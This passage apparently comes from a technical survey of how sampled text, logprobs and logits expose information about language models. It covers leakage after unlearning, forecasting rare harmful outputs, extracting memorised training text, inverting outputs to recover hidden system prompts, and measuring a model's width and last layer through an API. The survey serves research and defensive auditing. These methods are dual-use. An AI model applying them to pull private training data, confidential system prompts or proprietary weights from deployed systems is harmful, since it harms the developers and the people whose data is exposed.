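In a second experiment, Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to one question from TOFU, a test set whose questions concern 200 fictitious authors. Some unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores. For two older methods, the greedy score closely matched the average over sampled answers but did not show how much the answers varied. Greedy decoding can therefore reflect the typical answer fairly well and still miss the worst ones.

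Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of attempts. They drew 200 answers to each question and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include a leak. If c of the 200 answers leak, that probability is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two leaking answers out of 200, a selection of 64 contains at least one of them 54% of the time. On TOFU, an automatic classifier counted an answer as a leak if it implied the correct one. The table gives averages over the questions for a small Llama 3.2 model at a temperature of 1 without truncation. GradDiff, NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE-GradDiff are unlearning methods, the last of them the team's own.

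| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model in the second row never saw the information, yet the classifier found a leak in at least one of 128 answers for 62.2% of the questions. Lucky guesses accumulate over many attempts, as do any mistakes by the classifier, so a leak rate that rises with the number of attempts is not enough to show that a model remembers something. The gap between a model's leak rate and the retrained model's is better evidence. For NPO, this gap grows from 3.7 percentage points with one answer to 12.3 with 128. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model throughout, so these figures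 do not show that it failed to forget.

The same problem appears in one of the paper's examples, a question about the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. The model retrained without the article also produced 669 at least once in 64 samples.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. If the chance of NPO leaking in a single answer were 20.6% for every question, 16 answers would reveal a leak 97.5% of the time. The measured figure is 55.8%, because the leaks are concentrated in some of the questions.

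Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With a top-p of 0.2, extra attempts on TOFU made little difference even at a temperature of 1. This is expected because whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, top-p removes all the others. Without truncation, leakage grew with repeated attempts even at a temperature of 0.2. Once the sampler picks the first token of the forgotten answer, the model often gives the remaining tokens high probabilities, so one unlikely draw can be enough to produce the whole answer.

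Repeated sampling can also expose failures of safety training, since a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally comply. Scholten and colleagues compared greedy and sampled answers to harmful requests on three models and found that greedy decoding underestimated how often the answers were toxic.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

Developers cannot test a model on as many prompts as its customers will send. The prompts also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. If the probability is pᵢ for prompt i, the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer is

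1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusually risky prompts can account for most of this total, and a small test may not include any of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger set. They first measure the probability of the behaviour for every test prompt, including prompts that have not actually produced it. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values, using a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima:

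−ln Q(n) = C / nᵃ

Here Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and C and a are constants fitted to the test results. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose −ln Q is 8 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 6 for the riskiest in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.03% and 0.25%. The tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 4.5 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, or a probability of 1.1%, and applying it once more gives about 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000, or 3.4%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts could therefore anticipate prompts roughly 14 times as risky as the worst one in the test.

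To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking for instructions. For each prompt, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer from that answer's logprobs, without sampling. For two Claude models and their base models, they then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

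The forecasts were useful but imprecise, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts instead of just the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250. The main method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority of its forecasts must have missed by far more than the average. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

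A model can express the same harmful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed answer is also lower than the total probability of a harmful answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku accounted for this by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searching them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

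The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate this assumption, as would customers who find new uses for the model. The fit may also be poor if the test is too small to include the extreme prompts, and replacing a few of the top ten prompts can change the fit considerably. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, but a forecast for billions of prompts would extrapolate much further.

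### Extracting memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of the text they trained on. The usual test takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no result with a number of attempts. If p is the probability that one sampled answer reproduces the passage, the number of attempts needed for a chance s of at least one success is

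n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

One of their examples shows why greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage. Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the continuation but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding picked a different token and never returned to the original text. If it had picked the correct token there, every later correct token would have ranked first. With sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model reproduces the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, so it takes about six attempts on average, or 17 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

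As with the *Great Gatsby* passage, someone who has the model can calculate p in one pass. Hayes and colleagues confirmed the results by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. An outsider could do the same calculation through an interface that returns top-K logprobs and continues any text they supply. They would need a separate query for each token, and the result would be exact only if every correct token was among the top K.

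The team applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Highest rate with top-k sampling, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The rates in the last column assume a very large number of attempts. With only a few attempts, the greedy rate can overstate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction matches the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. The choice of measure can also change which model seems safer. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

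With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by chance without having memorised it. To test this, Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 emails from a spam classification dataset that was not in the training data. For 0.3% of these emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 attempts. The figure for the Enron emails was 4.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the emails come from different collections, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

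Others have since adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes it, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

### Near-verbatim copies

Testing only for exact matches misses near-copies, and a copy with one changed comma can do as much harm to privacy or copyright as an exact one. Cooper and colleagues count any continuation that differs from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements in 50. Adding up the probabilities of all such continuations is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50. Sampling can estimate the total but is slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

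They use a version of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, the search extends 20 partial continuations with each of their 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last extension, it has up to 800 complete continuations with known probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original text gives a lower limit on the total probability of all such near-copies, because the search may have discarded some. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

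The search works because a 50-token continuation with a total probability of at least 0.001 can include at most nine tokens that are not the model's top choice. Each such token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the total below 0.001. The threshold comes from a 2025 study of books in open-weight models by several of the same researchers.

For the *Gatsby* passage that Llama 1 reproduces exactly with a probability of 0.143, the near-verbatim total is at least 0.716. The team also tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

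| How the test counts a passage as extractable | Exact text | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The probability of a match is at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On this data, allowing small edits raised the greedy rate slightly more than replacing greedy decoding with probabilities did. The rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended.

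The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 4,324 for the 70-billion version. With the larger model, the exact text of 1,289 passages had a probability of zero because at least one token was not among the 40 most likely, but close variants were likely enough to count. These variants typically differed from the original by something as small as the spacing around a dash.

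### When the attacker chooses the settings

These extraction rates apply to one sampling configuration, but many interfaces let customers change it. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, calculate the most an attacker could gain by changing it. Suppose the correct next token is C, which ranks third in the five-token example with a probability of 0.089. Setting top-k to 3 removes D and E, and a very high temperature makes the remaining three tokens almost equally likely, so C's probability rises to nearly 1/3. No combination of temperature and top-k can raise the rth-ranked token's probability above 1/r, because the r − 1 tokens ranked above it remain at least as likely.

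Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on the probability of a whole passage. If 48 of 50 tokens rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fifth, the limit is 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/10, so extraction takes at least ten attempts on average. Liu and colleagues write this minimum average as 2ᵇ, where b is a number of bits, about 3.3 in this example. If every token ranks first, b is zero and greedy decoding produces the passage on the first attempt.

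An attacker could reach the limit only by knowing the rank of each correct token in advance and changing the settings for every token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers cannot do this. The measure is useful to a provider that wants a cautious estimate, but it does not predict how much text an ordinary customer would extract.

Fixed settings can also understate how much text is extractable. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on web text with a top-k of 40, the share of extractable passages stopped at about 1.5% even with 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages contained a token outside the top 40, so the model could never produce them at that setting. Additional training can reduce the risk under the worst-case measure too. On a collection of books, instruction training followed by training against verbatim copying cut the share of passages extractable within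 about four billion attempts from 20% to 0.4%.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A writer may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, even if the model never reproduces it. Membership tests try to answer this from the probabilities that the model gives to the book's own tokens. Liu and colleagues compare four common ones:

| Test | What it measures |
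|---|---|
| Loss | The average logprob of all tokens in the text |
| Min-K | The average logprob of the least likely tokens only |
| Zlib | The loss relative to how well a standard compression program shrinks the text |
| Reference model | The difference between the loss and that of another model |

The loss test is based on the assumption that a model predicts familiar text better. Min-K uses the tokens the model found hardest to predict, because unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few with very low probability. Simple text can score well on both tests even if it isn't familiar, and the other two tests are meant to correct for this. Suppose a standard legal notice has an average logprob of −0.5 in the model and −0.6 in a reference model, while a private letter has −1.5 and −2.5. By the loss test, the notice is more likely to be training text because its logprob is higher. By the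 reference test, the letter is more likely, because its logprob is 1.0 higher in the model than in the reference model, compared with 0.1 for the notice.

The same example shows why membership test results and extraction risk can differ. Extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text, whatever the reason, while membership tests are meant to detect the increase in probability that came from training on it. On a version of GPT-2 trained on Enron emails, Liu and colleagues found that the uncorrected tests, loss and Min-K, tracked extraction risk more closely than the corrected ones. Poor performance by membership tests therefore does not show that attackers will be unable to extract text. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, does not rule out extraction either. It restricts how much a text's presence in the training data can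 raise its probability, but a famous or formulaic passage may be highly probable anyway.

A model's ability to reproduce a passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu and colleagues found that some passages outside the training data were also easy to extract. Short passages are especially ambiguous because an "unseen" one may share most of its wording with text in the training data.

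Critics of membership tests also object that many benchmarks are confounded. Researchers outside a company rarely know exactly what a model trained on, so it is convenient to treat older documents as training texts and documents from after the training cutoff as unseen. The two groups then differ in dates, names and topics as well as in membership. A simple classifier could separate them by looking for recent events, without querying the model. A membership test may succeed for the same reason, so high accuracy on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the test detects training.

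A sound comparison requires splitting one collection of texts at random and training the model on only one part. Liu and colleagues did this with the Enron emails and found that the emails used in training were generally only slightly easier to extract than the others. Someone investigating a commercial model usually cannot make this comparison, because the developer would have had to set aside comparable texts before training.

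## Recovering hidden prompts from probabilities and text

Language model inversion means recovering a model's prompt, including any hidden instructions, from its output. The attacker usually trains a second model, called an inverter, on prompts paired with their outputs. Some inverters need thousands of token probabilities, while others need only text.

### Traces of the prompt in the next token's probabilities

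The hidden state, the internal vector used to compute the logits, depends on every token so far. Changing one early word can therefore shift the whole distribution slightly, even if the most likely next token stays the same. Suppose a change in the hidden prompt swaps the logits of D and E in the five-token example. A, B and C keep their probabilities, and the sampler still picks one of them 98.4% of the time, so a few sampled answers would not reveal the change. But an observer with all five logprobs would immediately see D's fall from −4.424 to −5.424.

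*Language Model Inversion* tests whether Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities retain traces of earlier words. The researchers replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's distributions at later positions with and without the change. The difference shrank towards zero further from the replaced word when measured in a way that gives most weight to likely tokens. But many bits of the stored probabilities still differed, which suggests that the trace remained mostly in the unlikely tokens.

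Someone with access to a model's hidden states can recover much more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovered every 20-token prompt in its test exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% when its search considered more candidates. Commercial interfaces do not return hidden states, so an outsider has to learn from examples how prompts relate to probabilities or text.

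### Training an inverter on probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* used 2.33 million prompts to train an inverter, which later papers call logit2text. For each prompt, the researchers ran the target model and recorded the probability of all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary at the first position of the answer. They then trained T5-base, a small model that turns one text into another, to produce the prompt from those probabilities.

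T5's input is one vector of 768 numbers per token. The researchers therefore split the list of 32,000 logprobs into 42 pieces, passed each through a small neural network, and gave T5 the resulting vectors as if they were a 42-token text. In a smaller-scale test, compressing the whole list into one vector made prompt recovery far worse.

Researchers score the recovered prompts in several ways:

- Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter recovers without any error.
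- Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the original with the share of the original's tokens that the inverter recovered.
- BLEU measures the overlap in short sequences of words, so word order matters.
- Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two prompts' meanings.

In one example, the prompt "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" was recovered as "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?" This fails exact match. Eight of the 11 recovered words are correct, and they cover eight of the original nine, so the word-level F1 is 80 out of 100.

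The inverter exactly recovered 23.4% of the prompts held out from training for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with a token F1 of 75.8. It often reproduced the form of a prompt but got the details wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

Scores fell sharply when the inverter received fewer probabilities. The researchers measured this with a smaller inverter and shorter prompts:

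| Probabilities given to the inverter | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 17.3 |
| Top 10 | 17.3 |
| Top 100 | 21.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 39.2 |
| Top 10,000 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, yet including the rest raises the score by more than 20 points. The first two scores are both 17.3, which is probably what the inverter gets by guessing a typical prompt. Ten logprobs from a single position therefore reveal almost nothing about the prompt, unless a logit bias lets the attacker recover the remaining logprobs.

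The researchers also trained an inverter on sampled text from the Llama 2 chat model. This inverter recovered no prompts exactly, but it often got the topic and many of the words, with a token F1 of 65.1.

Higher scores are possible. In the smaller-scale tests, enlarging the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised the F1 from 60.1 to 67.5. The size of the target model made almost no difference across four versions of GPT-2.

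### Using several steps of the answer

Logit2text uses only the first position of the answer, because a full distribution is expensive to obtain and store. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to use many positions. Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), works as follows, where D is the target's hidden dimension:

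1. The target answers with greedy decoding. At each step, the attacker obtains the logprobs of the same D + 1 tokens.
2. The attacker subtracts one of these logprobs from the others. This removes the constant that softmax adds to every logprob and leaves D differences between logits.
3. Each difference is a fixed weighted sum of the D numbers in the hidden state, because the last layer only multiplies that vector by a matrix. The D differences therefore contain the same information as the hidden state.
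4. A small network adjusts the length of these vectors to suit T5, which reads one vector per generated token and writes the prompt.

The compression loses no information because the hidden state determines the whole distribution. If the model in the five-token example had a hidden dimension of 2, three logprobs would normally be enough to determine the other two. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights in the third step because they are the same in every training example. The step fails if some of the chosen tokens have nearly redundant weights, so Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens, chosen at random.

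For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older method would need 100,277 logprobs per prompt. PILS would need about 4,600 per step, so 21 steps would still cost less. With only one step, PILS scored about the same as logit2text, which supports the claim that the compression is lossless. The gains came from adding steps, as these exact-match rates for Llama 2 Chat show:

| Inverter | Held-out prompts | Code prompts | Anthropic's assistant prompts |
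|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2text, version tuned for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and given 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The inverters had not trained on the collections in the last two columns. Giving the 16-step inverter 32 steps, without retraining it, raised its score on code prompts from 23.4% to 56.7%. Nazir and colleagues attribute such gains to models repeating or paraphrasing parts of the prompt as they answer. In one case, the word "fear" in the answer helped the inverter recover "afraid". Other words, such as "felt", became recoverable without any similar word appearing in the answer.

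Newer models may be harder to invert. With the same number of steps, PILS recovered 32.6% of held-out prompts from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45.4% from Llama 2 Chat. The researchers suspect that more thorough safety and instruction training explains the difference.

Hidden system messages were much harder to recover than user prompts. Token F1 was 88.9 on held-out user prompts, but 38.3 on a collection of role-playing instructions and 34.1 on instructions from custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. Additional training on 50 examples from each collection raised those two scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Nazir and colleagues think models learn in training not to reveal system messages. The messages' length and style may also have made them harder to recover, because the inverter had learned mainly from short instructions.

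PILS also lost much of its accuracy on models other than the one it had trained on. Token F1 on held-out prompts fell from 84.2 on the original Llama model to 47.4 on a larger Llama 2 model and 37.7 on Mistral. To transfer an inverter between families with different vocabularies, the researchers used the tokens that both vocabularies share (24,184 for Llama 2 and Mistral). They found the Llama hidden state that best reproduced Mistral's logprobs for those tokens and gave the inverter the corresponding Llama output.

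This matters because training a new inverter for a closed model would be very expensive. Two million prompts with 16 steps each and 4,600 logprobs per step come to about 147 billion logprobs, which only someone who can run the model directly could realistically collect. The high scores in the table come from open models, where collecting logprobs is easy.

### Recovering prompts from text alone

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, an inverter that needs no probabilities and instead takes 64 sampled answers to each hidden prompt. It processes each answer separately before combining the results, to limit memory use. Trained on only 30,000 prompts, it recovered 21.1% of held-out prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, almost as many as logit2text did with full probabilities. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised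 BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7.

For system prompts, the 64 outputs came from only four ordinary requests, each for 16 short items, such as sentences describing the chatbot or questions a user could ask it. A filter for suspicious requests would have little to detect. *Language Model Inversion* had described returning only text at a temperature of 0 as the one foolproof protection. That prevents an attacker from getting different answers to the same question, but the attacker can still ask different questions, so it would probably not protect a system prompt.

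Output2prompt transferred to Mistral better than PILS did, with a token F1 of 61.0 compared with 37.7. Nazir and colleagues suggest that an inverter trained on text has to learn more general patterns, while one trained on probabilities relies on details of a particular model. On Llama 2 Chat itself, PILS was far more accurate, recovering up to 60.5% of the code prompts and 13.0% of Anthropic's assistant prompts exactly, compared with 16.9% and 1.2% for output2prompt.

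Two later methods need fewer outputs. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inv²A, which uses one output to recover a user prompt and eight to recover a system prompt. It assumes that the attacker has the target model's weights. A trained encoder turns the observed text into vectors, which the unmodified target model takes as input to generate the prompt. The idea is that a model that maps prompts to answers already contains much of what is needed to map answers back to prompts.

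Inv²A had a higher token F1 than output2prompt on user prompts from eight collections (65.9 vs. 60.2) and on synthetic system prompts (53.3 vs. 49.9). However, output2prompt had scored 73.8 on the same kind of system prompts in its own paper, with 64 outputs and GPT-3.5 as the target, so the comparison does not show that Inv²A would do better when many outputs are available. In another test, using an unrelated model, Qwen2, instead of the target to write the recovered prompt lowered the F1 only from 60.0 to 58.3. Having the exact weights may therefore matter less than the method's premise suggests.

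Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, train a model to generate text backwards. To make the training data, they have the target model write a text starting from each token in its vocabulary, then reverse those texts. After further training on 400 prompts with their answers, the backward model reads one answer from end to start and keeps generating backwards to produce the prompt. It recovered 64.8% of prompts exactly from a small Qwen3 model, compared with 25.4% for the best version of output2prompt they tested.

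That result comes from only 100 test prompts, and the prompts in the experiment were about 25 to 30 tokens long. They came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and may have been unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues had found that output2prompt recovered almost no ShareGPT prompts exactly. The backward model's exact-match rate fell to 17% when the target was Llama 2 7B.

| Method | What the attacker needs from the target | Outputs per hidden prompt |
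|---|---|---|
| Logit2text, *Language Model Inversion* | All probabilities at one position | 1 distribution |
| PILS, Nazir and colleagues | Just over D logprobs at each step | 1 answer, usually 16 to 64 steps |
| Output2prompt, Zhang and colleagues | Text | 64 |
| Inv²A, Ye and colleagues | Text and the model's weights | 1 for user prompts, 8 for system prompts |
| PTP, Suhail and colleagues | Text | 1 |

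The last column excludes the outputs needed for training, which for PTP means at least one generated text for every token in the vocabulary.

### What counts as a recovered prompt

Someone who wants to clone a chatbot needs only a prompt that makes a model behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on cosine similarity, which for output2prompt stayed above 80 out of 100 even on unfamiliar prompts. But poor recoveries also score highly on this measure. In *Language Model Inversion*, GPT-3.5 guessed prompts from the most likely next tokens with a token F1 of only 19.4, yet its cosine similarity was 77.9. Output2prompt's 84.2 on ShareGPT is modest by comparison, and GPT-4o judged that only 43.8% of the prompts it recovered there were likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals.

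Automatic judges are unreliable too. On the role-playing instructions, extra training raised output2prompt's cosine similarity from 83.9 to 92.0, while GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. A more direct test is to run the recovered prompt and compare its answers with the original answers. In Suhail and colleagues' test, 61.8% matched exactly.

An attacker looking for private information needs the exact words, which inverters are much worse at recovering. The inverter in *Language Model Inversion*, using Llama 2 Chat's full probabilities, recovered 84% of country names in one set of test prompts, but only 5.6% of first names and 1.8% of surnames.

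Output2prompt loses detail when it recovers long system prompts, because it learned to write prompts of about 200 tokens and does so whatever the length of the original. When the originals averaged 433 tokens, the recovered versions averaged 204, so much of the content must have been missing. Token F1 fell to 61.8, from 74.5 at the usual length, but cosine similarity was 97.4, almost the same as for shorter prompts.

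Inversion may be unnecessary if the model repeats its prompt when asked. With the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, the best of 20 such requests recovered 61.5% of code prompts and 64.5% of Anthropic's assistant prompts exactly, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for a PILS inverter. However, the researchers picked the best request after seeing the results, and the average request recovered less than 15%. None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version, which had instructions not to reveal its prompt.

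No method can recover an instruction that has not affected the outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a chatbot that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", then as a futurist. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian instructions. Different prompts can also produce the same text, as Ye and colleagues point out with "1+1" and "3-1". If the model answers only "2" to both, an attacker can't tell from the text which one the user asked, but might be able to tell from the probabilities.

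## How logits reveal a model's width and its last layer

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 logits at each step, but it computes them from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers. PILS used this fact to compress a model's outputs, and an outsider can also use it to measure the model's hidden dimension, or width, and recover most of the information in its last layer. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues independently did this to models that OpenAI offered only through an API.

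### Why logits follow a pattern

The last layer multiplies the hidden vector u, which has h numbers, by a matrix W:

z = W u

W has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in u by the matching weight in the token's row and adding the results.

The table shows a model with four tokens and a width of two. The last three columns give its logits for three hidden vectors.

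| Token | Row of W | u = (1, 2) | u = (3, 1) | u = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third hidden vector is the sum of the first two, so its logits are the sum of their logits. Every other hidden vector with two entries is also some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its logits are the same combination of the first two logit columns. This model's lists of four logits therefore all lie on one plane in four-dimensional space. In general, the logit vectors of a model of width h lie in a space of at most h dimensions, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image.

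This restriction can make some outputs impossible. In the table, the row for token 1 is the average of the rows for tokens 2 and 4, so its logit is always the average of theirs. An average is never larger than both numbers, so token 1 can at best tie for first place, whatever the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an outsider who has collected a model's image could look for such tokens without seeing W.

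### Measuring the width

To find h, the attacker sends more than h different prompts and counts how many of the resulting logit vectors are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With exact arithmetic, the count would stop rising at h. But rounding errors make every vector differ slightly from any combination of the others, so the attacker needs a way to ignore small deviations.

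Singular values can show the width even when the logits contain small errors. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the vectors' size as possible, and gives each direction a singular value that measures its share. For the three logit vectors in the table, the singular values are 12.5, 2.9 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is two. If an error changed the 4 in the last column to 4.01, the third value would be about 0.005 instead of zero. The first value would be about four times the second, and the second about 550 times the third. Carlini and colleagues find the largest ratio between consecutive values and take the number of values before that drop as the width, which here is still two.

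The attacker needs more prompts than the model's width. With fewer than 2,048 prompts to Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, every singular value was substantial, so the width could not be determined. Beyond 2,048, extra prompts added only tiny values. The attacker does not need every token's logit, because the logits of slightly more tokens than the width normally have the same number of dimensions as the full list. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this cuts the number of logits to collect per prompt by a factor of more than 20.

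Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models with direct access to the logits:

| Model | True width | Measured width | Typical error in the recovered last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| Llama 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

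The measured width of GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768 because its hidden vectors barely use about a dozen of their dimensions. The missing dimensions appear only when the model runs at higher numerical precision than usual. Storing the weights of Llama 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, however, made no meaningful difference to the measured width or to the number of prompts needed.

### Using logprobs instead of logits

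Commercial interfaces return logprobs, and the constant separating these from the logits differs from prompt to prompt. In the four-token example, the constants for the three hidden vectors are 3.440, 5.420 and 7.185. The logprobs for the third vector are therefore no longer the sum of the other two:

| Token | Logprob, u = (1, 2) | Logprob, u = (3, 1) | Sum of the two | Logprob, u = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
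| 1 | −2.440 | −2.420 | −4.860 | −3.185 |
| 2 | −1.440 | −4.420 | −5.860 | −4.185 |
| 3 | −0.440 | −1.420 | −1.860 | −0.185 |
| 4 | −3.440 | −0.420 | −3.860 | −2.185 |

The last two columns differ by the same 1.675 in every row. Shifting all values up or down together can add one dimension, so an attacker who used raw logprobs could measure a width of three.

Subtracting each list's average, as in the five-token example, removes it. The three centred lists are (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), (−0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75) and (−0.75, −1.75, 2.25, 0.25), and the third is again the sum of the first two.

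Centring also discards some information about W. Because of shift invariance, an attacker who has only probabilities cannot tell W from a version with the same vector added to every row.

### Recovering the last layer

The singular value decomposition that gives the width h also partly reveals the last layer's weight matrix W. The decomposition's h main directions span the same space as the columns of W, so the attacker obtains W G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes those columns.

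In the four-token example, the attacker might recover the rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) instead of the real ones. Multiplying these by the hidden vector (−1, 2) gives the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0, the same logits the real matrix gives for (1, 2). Every hidden vector in the original model has a corresponding vector that produces the same logits with the recovered matrix. The attacker cannot tell from the outputs which pair the model uses, because a developer could rewrite the earlier layers to produce either set of hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker therefore cannot recover W exactly from the outputs of a model with the usual design.

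The errors in the earlier table were measured after aligning each recovered layer with the real weights, using the G that gave the best match. An attacker could not do this alignment because it requires the real weights. Guessing the weights at random would give a typical error of about 0.02, at least 33 times as large as any error in the table.

In theory, an attacker can remove some of the ambiguity. Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere, and working out the stretched shape from the logits leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection. This roughly halves the number of unknown values, from h² to h²/2. But for a width of 4,096, the method would need about 8.4 million full logit vectors and an impractical amount of computation, and Carlini and colleagues tried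 it only on a 14-million-parameter model. They also suggest that an attacker might benefit when providers store weights in 4 or 8 bits, because only the right G would turn the recovered numbers into values that those few bits can represent, but searching for such a G is extremely hard in general.

The outputs can also reveal which of two common rescaling methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries, which removes a dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector that restores it. RMSNorm does not subtract the average. If the attacker averages the logit vectors over all prompts and subtracts the result from each prompt's logits, the fixed vector's effect cancels, so the measured width falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on open models and saw the expected drop for ada and babbage,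 two older OpenAI models they believed used LayerNorm.

### Rebuilding the full distribution with logit bias

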